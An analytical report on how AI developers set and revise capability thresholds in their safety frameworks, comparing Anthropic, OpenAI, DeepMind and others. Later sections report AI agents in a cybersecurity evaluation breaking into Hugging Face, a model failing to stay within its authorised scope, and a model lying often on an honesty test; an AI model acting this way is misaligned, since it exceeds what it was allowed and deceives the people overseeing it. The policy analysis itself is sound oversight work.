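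DeepMind's margin is an "alert threshold", which should warn the company that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off the alert, DeepMind analyses how close the model is to that level. If the company decides that the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, its response may include "updating the alert threshold". This is sensible after a false alarm, but it also lets the people who receive the warning raise the level that triggers the next one.

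Experts use their judgement at each of these points, and DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Experts can correct scores that are misleadingly high or low, for example by noticing that a model that scores well on written questions gives poor advice when an experiment fails. Outsiders cannot easily check these corrections, because they depend on knowledge that the experts may not publish.

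People inside the company make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that decisions on whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves unclear when review is compulsory. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally sign off, but the board and the separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes DeepMind's new governance section as thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

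A signatory who is responsible for revenue has a reason to accept a doubtful result that permits a launch. If the signatory is wrong, later safeguards may not catch the mistake. DeepMind deems the risk acceptable when its assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the company's capability levels, so a model that wrongly passes also skips the assessment of residual risk that would otherwise follow.

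### When a model does well on every test

A test can become too easy for models before it shows whether they have crossed a threshold. Suppose experts average 60 on a biology quiz with 100 questions, and three successive models score 94, 96 and 97. The quiz can no longer show how much each model has improved, and it never tested whether a novice could finish the laboratory work with a model's help. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" was this kind of situation. A longer trial with novices might help, but the developer has to decide what to do in the meantime.

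Whether a developer declares a threshold crossed depends on whether its rule requires proof of a crossing or proof that there was none. Suppose the developer's experts see a 30% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If the rule is to assume a crossing until someone can rule it out, the developer must add safeguards. If the rule is to wait for proof of a crossing, the developer can go ahead on the same evidence. The first rule produces more false alarms but misses fewer dangers.

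OpenAI used both standards for Astra within a month. On 7 August 2026, it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. By 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more tests, it believed that Astra met the threshold. When a developer has not declared a crossing, outsiders need to know which of the two standards it applies.

Judgement matters even more for automated AI research. To apply its doubling criterion, Anthropic must estimate how fast AI would have progressed without significant help from AI, then decide whether automation plausibly explains the difference. The company clarified in July 2026 that a model would not cross the threshold if AI's contribution only offset a slowdown from other causes, because progress might then stay steady instead of accelerating. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult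 to operationalize".

Anthropic's decision about whether a model has crossed this threshold also affects how much outsiders get to see. If Anthropic decides that the model has crossed it, and the public version of a risk report covering that model leaves out important information, the company must obtain a full external review of the report. If Anthropic decides that the model has not crossed it, this requirement does not apply, though the trust can still request a review. Anthropic says it is working towards making reviews a regular practice.

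### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the written safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a smaller developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The paper also calculates what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve.

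| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Developers could greatly improve their governance by copying each other, but copying would help much less with thresholds. Setting a tolerable level of risk and turning it into measurable limits is part of risk analysis and evaluation, where a developer that combined the best existing practices would still score only 28%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk.

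These percentages compare documents with a demanding standard that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had earlier proposed with others. The scores involve subjective judgement and record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Anthropic and DeepMind have since replaced their frameworks. A careful company that writes little down would score badly, so the low scores are stronger evidence that outsiders can hold developers to little than that developers behave carelessly.

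### Deriving capability thresholds from risk

Developers can make thresholds less arbitrary by first deciding how much risk is tolerable and then working out which abilities would exceed it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and point to industries that already have such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

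The earlier example with invented figures shows how a developer can derive capability thresholds from a risk threshold. In it, ten groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and society accepts at most one extra attack in a thousand years, or 0.001 a year. Without safeguards, a model stays within this limit if it raises each group's chance of success by no more than 0.001 ÷ 10 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. This is the first capability threshold, above which the developer needs safeguards. If those safeguards keep 95% of the groups from getting the model's help, the model can raise the chance of success of each group it still helps by up to 0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002 before it reaches the second threshold and the developer needs stronger safeguards.

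Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. Such a limit also helps a company divide its safety effort consistently among dangers, and it avoids committing the company too early to particular safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues' main reservation is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. In the example, assuming that a hundred groups are trying instead of ten cuts both capability thresholds to a tenth. A fixed limit also gives the company an incentive to estimate risks as low. A developer that assumed its safeguards stop 99% of groups instead of 95% could let a model raise each group's chance of success by five times as much without changing the official limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds,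 then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also say regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, because choosing it means weighing harms to the public against benefits.

Anterola and colleagues tried to do this for the whole industry by proposing a common minimum threshold, which companies could make stricter, and a shared way of measuring it. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the probability of success and the harm per success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and adjust for how freely the developer releases the model. An attacker has to complete several stages, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each one. If four stages each succeed half the time, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If a model raises each stage to 70%, the attack succeeds 24% of the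 time, so a moderate improvement at each stage nearly quadruples the harm.

The method works best for cyberattacks, but even there the data are weak. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. A model that increased harm by 1% would therefore add $5 billion a year by the global estimate, or $166 million by the reported losses. The researchers treat the reported losses as a lower bound and describe their other inputs, such as success rates and the effect of release conditions, as illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they propose a floor based on the observed rate of AI progress, which they say already covers the wording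 of all three companies.

A shared threshold also requires a measure that means the same thing in every laboratory. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity scores, the index his company favours, are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Experts agree more about who should set thresholds than about how to set them. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in late 2024 to rate 98 statements, and 166 took part. The project, which involved Oxford's AI governance initiative and the OECD, also held a public consultation. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should publicly disclose any breach. They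 also agreed that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. They did not agree on how to justify particular thresholds, how many levels there should be, or what a company should do after a breach, besides reporting it.

The survey is weaker evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea at all. It did not ask that question directly, and it acknowledges that its questionnaire may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Most of the invitations went to members of an OECD expert network, and only about 115 people answered the later questions.

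### Do frameworks imply too much confidence?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, raises a more fundamental objection. They argue that developers write as if they understood the dangers much better than they do. The essay reviews five frameworks that were in force in early 2025. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in which authors speak only for themselves.

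Their central point is that a test gives a lower bound on a model's ability, since the model can do at least what it did under test conditions, but a developer that declares a model to be below a threshold treats the result as an upper bound. To illustrate this, they add words that they think the companies left out. For example, they would insert "we assess to" before "pose risks of severe harm" in DeepMind's description of models. They also object that developers guard only against the dangers they can foresee. Because a model's abilities tend to rise together, a model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed one that nobody thought to list.

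Collman and colleagues want developers to publish an estimate of the total risk they impose, the reliability of their safeguards, the chance that their tests miss a danger, and the residual risk they are willing to accept, with an explanation of each number. They believe honest figures would show the work to be reckless, and that companies therefore have a reason not to produce them. A reader can reject that belief and still agree that developers should publish the chance that their tests miss a danger.

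Developers have since addressed some of this criticism. Anthropic analyses residual risk and has also committed to acknowledging when it considers the risk from a model significant, though it does not promise to give a probability. DeepMind now describes how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but its rule for models that appear to be below every level still includes no stated allowance for the chance that the assessment is wrong.

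Koessler and colleagues also want an explicit limit on risk, but while estimates are poor, they would let companies continue to decide mainly by capability thresholds, because a bad estimate could mislead the companies. Collman and colleagues answer that a guess with its uncertainty stated is better than an unstated assumption that the risk is low, and that a developer who can't justify the risk should stop.

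Defenders of the frameworks usually argue that they are early versions which developers will improve with use. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and hopes that its recommendations will become more specific. DeepMind expects its framework to "evolve substantially". Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field with so little experience. If developers had waited until they could write precise thresholds, critics would have had much less to compare and correct.

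This is a good reason to publish an imprecise threshold, but it gives outsiders little reason to rely on one. Learning from use is also harder when the harm is a catastrophe. Collman and colleagues note that cars were mass-produced for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt, a delay that society could survive because each crash did limited harm. Developers of frontier models would have to learn mainly from near misses and criticism. Revisions also don't always make a framework stronger. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and concluded that the frameworks currently work better for helping a company improve than for letting outsiders hold it to account.

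## How developers rewrite their thresholds

Anthropic's change log gives a reason for nearly every change to its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Anthropic also posts marked-up copies of the changes, except for the two largest rewrites, in October 2024 and February 2026. The newest version in the log is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. In November the company was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

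| Date | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and adapt on its own triggers ASL-3 safeguards. | The same ability triggers more testing and faster preparation. | At the level first considered, this ability does not call for ASL-3. | Seven months before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. |
| October 2024 | Run tests specified in advance, every three months. | Argue that each model is far enough from the thresholds, every six months. | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the short interval rushed the work. | After Anthropic had missed the interval by three days. |
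| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one. | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level. | Thresholds do not fall into neat groups. | Two months before the first move up. |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised. | It need not stop any sophisticated insider or any insider whom a state has compromised. | Few employees could steal the weights, and mass misuse is likelier through jailbreaks. | The month in which Anthropic activated ASL-3. |
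| February 2026 | Do not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. | Publish goals and risk reports, and delay in certain cases that depend on rivals. | One developer's pause may not lower the total risk. | Before the higher safety levels, but with one research threshold already hard to rule out. |
| May 2026 | Novel weapons: the model significantly helps, for example, expert-backed teams cause harm far beyond COVID-19. | The model substitutes for scarce specialists, and the harm is comparable to COVID-19 or worse. | The new wording fits the feared threat better. | Anthropic did not say how near its models were. |
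| July 2026 | AI research: progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help. | Progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped much. | AI might only be offsetting a slowdown. | A week before the date at which METR judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold. |

Some of the smaller changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic let its trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing when it removes material from a public report, but it also stopped promising all regular staff the complete version.

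### Looser tests in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed numbers and tests in its policy with qualitative requirements and listed four ways it had fallen short of the old policy. One round of tests finished three days late. Testers had replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe.

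The company dealt with three of the four shortfalls by changing the policy. It lengthened the interval, removed the ambiguity about placeholder tasks and dropped the fixed margin. It responded to the fourth, the missing techniques, by starting to track the gaps.

Anthropic's better reason for doubling the interval between tests was that frequent testing left its teams little time to improve them. The three-day delay was a poor reason. Anthropic also reasonably objected to the sixfold margin, which testers could not measure with any confidence. The replacement was stricter in one respect, because the company now had to argue that a model was safely below a threshold instead of just running a list of tests, but the company itself judged whether that argument was good enough.

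The 2025 changes took effect shortly before the old rules would have mattered. In March, Anthropic dropped a requirement to have tests for the fourth safety level by the time it had a model at the third. It treated a model as having reached the third level that May. Also in May, it removed some insiders from the list of attackers that security at the third level (ASL-3) had to stop. Anthropic argued that a biological catastrophe would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access. An insider who leaked the weights publicly would also give many people access, so the argument depends on such leaks being rare. An outside security expert could assess whether they are rare without knowing the company's motives.

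### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended the general commitment to pause when safeguards were not ready. GovAI notes that this commitment had covered both development and deployment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

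Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plan on automated AI research. It recommends that every developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even malicious insiders could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, with controls that also apply to the chief executive. Its own plan includes ambitious security projects, central records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and a risk report with outside review. If its protections fall short of the recommendation, Anthropic must report the gap but can often continue.

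Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals, is meant to provide some of the pressure that the pause commitment used to provide. Anthropic calls these "public goals" that it will openly grade itself on, and it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an in-house method for finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027 that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026, based on its own comparison with rewards programmes run between April and September. Roadmap goals can evidently lead to useful work, but if Anthropic misses one, it only has to explain itself, whereas missing a safeguard under the old policy was supposed to stop its next model.

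Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Since March 2025, the company had kept a separate threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the removal, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but admitted that ruling it out was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. The company had already promised reports on sabotage by its most capable models, and version 3.0 made such analysis a regular part of its risk reports. Anthropic therefore still has to do much of the required work, but without a clear trigger for it.

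### Three definitions of faster AI research

The remaining threshold for AI research has had three definitions. Under the February 2026 definition, a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, specified the rate of progress. That is harder to reach, because twice as much research effort usually produces less than twice as much progress. The April version also added that a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost.

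In April, Anthropic compared the actual rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In July, it added a comparison with the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Progress now has to be double both rates. Anthropic also changed "could lead" to "seems likely to lead" in its requirement that the trend point to further acceleration.

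Suppose a developer's models used to improve by at most 14 points a year on some index, would now improve by 10 without AI's help, and actually improve by 22. The developer has crossed the threshold under the April rule, which in this case required 20 points, but not under the July rule, which requires 28. When Anthropic changed the rule, the only problem it spelled out was that AI might merely offset a slowdown. Here AI has done more than that, because progress is more than 50% faster than ever before. The new rule therefore excludes cases that the stated reason doesn't cover.

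Anthropic changed the threshold's definition when it was already unclear whether its models had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. METR had access to a private version of the report and other confidential data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in a related report that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. When an estimate is this close to two, small changes in the definition can decide whether the threshold has been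 crossed.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision reflected its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The July revision may have delayed the declaration, but it did not prevent it. Any delay could also have been honest, since UA.News reports that Anthropic had acknowledged that it did not always recognise a significant acceleration immediately.

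### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI made a similar move from scores to judgement in April 2025. Under the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it rated each model low, medium, high or critical after applying safeguards. It could release only models rated medium or below and continue developing only those rated high or below. The 2025 framework keeps only the high and critical levels and applies them to what a model can do before safeguards. OpenAI may release a model at the high level if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework.

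The reorganisation sensibly separates a model's ability from the quality of its safeguards. But it also replaces a required rating for the safeguarded model with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient. Outsiders can compare a rating with the stated limit more easily than they can check such a judgement.

OpenAI promised in August 2026 to rewrite its rules, after an accident in July. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework's safeguards for High models apply mainly to release, so a rule that also covered internal tests would close a gap. In October, OpenAI had new controls in place but was still using the 2025 thresholds, and outsiders could not yet tell whether a future model would face a stricter limit.

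### When rivals affect the rules

OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's version 3.0 both contain clauses that depend on what competitors do. Each company decides for itself whether the conditions hold.

| Case | What must be true | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will. | It requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delays as needed while it believes it has a significant lead. |
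| Anthropic's rivals are careful | There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong safety argument. | It matches or exceeds their protection as best it can tell, and delays until it can. |
| One rival has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard cuts risk significantly and that Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. | It makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay. |
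| OpenAI faces a careless rival | OpenAI rigorously confirms that the rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. | It may lower its own requirements if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, it says so publicly, and it stays more protective than the rival and shares evidence of this. |

Anthropic does not promise to delay in the case that worries it most, in which at least one close rival has weak safeguards. The clauses that require a delay apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it would use its own judgement at the time.

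The clauses also treat uncertainty differently. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies. Its commitments to delay require clear or strong evidence about rivals, so if it is unsure, it can usually proceed. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival lacks comparable ones, so the same uncertainty should leave its requirements in place. On paper, OpenAI's clause is harder to use as an excuse, although the word "meaningfully" gives OpenAI considerable room.

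The clause about Anthropic's lead stops applying once the company lacks clear evidence that no rival will soon develop a comparable or better model, even if no rival has released one. News coverage simplified this condition. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

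This distinction became more important after Anthropic declared in November that it had met the AI research threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. If Anthropic paused because of the clause about its lead, its obligation would end when it no longer believed it was well ahead, but if it paused voluntarily, it could choose any condition for ending the pause.

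### From a limit on risk to a comparison

An absolute limit caps the risk from a developer's models whatever other companies do, while a marginal comparison measures how much those models add to existing risk. If Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal comparison to justify going ahead, it must explain the comparison in its risk report. It must describe its rivals' abilities and safeguards, the benefits of proceeding, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements give outsiders more to examine, but they do not cap the risk.

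A series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the industry's models create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, and every developer considers a 10% increase in the existing risk too small to matter. If each release adds 10%, the first raises the chance to 1.1%, the second to 1.21%, and the 24th to almost 10%, although no developer has broken its rule. A fixed limit of 2% would have blocked the eighth release.

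Weaker safeguards can spread in a similar way. In the earlier weapons example, a model adds 0.0005 expected attacks a year if its safeguards stop 95% of the groups trying to misuse it. Three such models with separate groups of attackers add 0.0015, or about one attack in 670 years. If one developer's safeguards weaken until they stop only 50%, and the other two developers then lower theirs to 55%, the total rises to 0.005 + 0.0045 + 0.0045 = 0.014, or one attack in about 70 years. The other two can still truthfully say that they are safer than the first. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk should prevent such large steps, if OpenAI estimates their effect on risk correctly.

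The comparison is more reasonable if all three models face the same attackers. Suppose ten groups can choose any model and all pick the one whose safeguards stop 50% of misuse. They cause 0.005 expected attacks a year whether the other two companies stop 95% or 55% of misuse. In that case, a careful company that keeps its strict safeguards inconveniences legitimate customers without preventing attacks.

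This argument does not apply to accidents that originate inside each company. If three developers each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3%. One company's dangerous model does not make another's less dangerous. A developer that relies on marginal risk therefore needs to show that its rivals' models would cause the same harm anyway, not just that those rivals are also taking risks.

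### The case for revising the promise, and against

Anthropic defends its changes first by pointing to how little anyone knew in 2023. Language models were mainly chat programs then, but by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The company had deliberately left its higher safety levels mostly undefined. Even a long laboratory trial that it supported left biological risks in the "zone of ambiguity", partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A rule written without this experience could require the wrong safeguards or stop the wrong model.

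Anthropic argues that one company cannot build every safeguard alone. It cites a RAND report that calls protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time such protection was needed, but by 2026 it thought politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

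Its central argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence policy. Anthropic said in February that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the original commitments, advocated the rewrite. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thinks the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and aspirational goals are better.

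There is also a case for a company saying in advance that it no longer intends to follow a rule, rather than waiting until the rule applies and then reinterpreting it. Anthropic did so, which lets employees, customers and governments plan accordingly instead of taking false comfort from a promise that nobody expects the company to keep.

How well a lone pause works depends on how rivals respond, which Anthropic could not know in February. Amodei later called for a voluntary global slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed. The companies' stated support suggests that rivals' plans can change, which weakens an argument that depends on their progress being fixed, though it does not show that they would have stopped if Anthropic had paused alone. The defence also holds only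 if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its own models add, which the company has an obvious interest in believing.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI policy, makes a different objection in an April 2026 essay. He argues that people relied on Anthropic's promises when making important decisions, and that breaking those promises makes it harder to trust the company or to coordinate with other laboratories and governments. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but he thinks a company must still face consequences for breaking its word, even if it had a strong reason. In a second essay, he describes version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

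Anthropic can answer that it always intended the policy to change with experience. That is a good answer to anyone who relied on a particular test or interval, but it is weaker for the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, because in 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment" not to do so. A new employee or a legislator could have expected that central promise to last while accepting that the details would change.

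Karnofsky and Mowshowitz could both be right. A promise may have been unwise from the start, and people may still have lost something when the company withdrew it. Their disagreement matters most for future promises. If Karnofsky is right, outsiders should prefer modest goals that a company will meet. Mowshowitz's objection implies that they should also want to know what the company would lose by abandoning those goals.

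### Corrections and removed constraints

A revision can correct a rule that gave wrong results about danger, remove a constraint that gave inconvenient but possibly correct results, or do both. Anthropic's July change stopped the company from mistaking steady progress for acceleration, but it also excluded cases in which progress really had accelerated.

The timing of a revision is useful evidence but can mislead. A revision made as models approach a threshold is suspicious because the developer then has more reason to abandon its earlier commitment. But developers also learn most about a threshold at that point, so genuine corrections will cluster there too. The October 2024 decision to stop treating self-copying as a trigger for ASL-3 could have been a genuine correction or a self-serving change. To tell which, an outsider would need Anthropic's latest test results for that ability and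 its analysis of why the ability was not dangerous enough to need the safeguards.

A developer could settle much of the uncertainty by applying both the old and new rules to its newest model and publishing the results. If the model passes or fails under both, the revision made no immediate difference. If it fails only under the old rule, the developer should explain why that failure was a false alarm, using evidence that does not depend on the new definition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on changes to the policy, including the new thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, where such a comparison would fit.

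Comparing a revision with its stated reason also helps. A company that finds a test unreliable has a reason to replace it, but not necessarily to relax the safeguards that depended on it. A company that says a safeguard is impossible should be able to show what it tried and how far those attempts fell short. If a company says rivals would overtake it, it should say how large a lead it would need to pause.

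The direction of many revisions is more informative than any single revision. Some errors are likely to make a rule too lax, so a developer that only corrects errors should sometimes tighten its thresholds, even when this delays a product. Anthropic's record is mixed. It strengthened its reporting and outside review, and in May 2026 it lowered the scale of harm required to meet its novel weapons threshold, but it also raised the level of model capability required. The changes that most directly affected whether it would have to stop came in February and July 2026, and they made stopping less likely.

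## What developers did when thresholds were reached

Anthropic and OpenAI have several times declared that a model had reached a threshold, or had come so close that they could not rule it out. To judge how much difference those thresholds made, outsiders have to consider what each company would have done without them.

### Anthropic's biological safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, before it knew whether its newest model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In an October 2026 statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's biological filters block many harmless requests so that almost no dangerous ones get through. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise looser ones.

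The threshold probably affected this decision. The written rule made Anthropic finish the filters and the extra security before release instead of afterwards, although any developer might have added some filter to avoid blame for an attack. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers its security had to stop, so it met a standard it had just relaxed.

### OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity, February 2026

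OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

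OpenAI argued in its defence that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before OpenAI released the model.

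Under OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguards depend on an ability that the company cannot reliably detect, so a model could have the ability without triggering them. The rating seems to have placed little burden on OpenAI. It led to some safeguards and a public label, but the disputed requirement did not delay the launch.

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and describes two other cases from its records. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. An outsider would expect a score just inside the limit from Goodhart's law, but one such score does not prove that xAI trained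 the model to pass.

Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the earlier model still applied, then said that Google had run more and that these confirmed the launch was safe. Outsiders had to take the spokesperson's word for this, whereas they could see xAI's breach for themselves because xAI had named a test and a number.

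### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's longest known delay was not prompted by a threshold. According to Amodei, the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. He estimates that the company lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

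Anthropic had removed cybersecurity from the categories in its Responsible Scaling Policy that same February, so no written limit required it to wait. The delay is evidence that the company's leaders will sometimes give up sales because of a danger, and that the list of thresholds is a poor guide to when they will.

The size of the sacrifice is harder to judge. The estimate is Amodei's own, and Anthropic could lose revenue from a withheld model while still using it to build the next one. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, rated themselves about six times as productive with Mythos 5 as without AI.

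Restricted access has since become a regular way of selling the technology. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, as two variants of the same underlying model, with Mythos open only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. This costs much less than withholding the model from everyone.

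### GPT-6 Astra and the model after it

OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that when the company said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company stopped one kind of training, reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

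OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, 27 days after the company's first warning. The Critical rating changed what customers could do with Astra. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

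OpenAI lost some weeks of training to the pauses, but the threshold was only one possible reason for them. On 20 July the company had discovered that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which would have given any developer reason to tighten its controls. The limits on Astra's cyber abilities are easier to attribute to the threshold, because they address the danger that the Critical level describes.

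At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical level for this problem. The nearest entry, on OpenAI's separate research list, is a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards.

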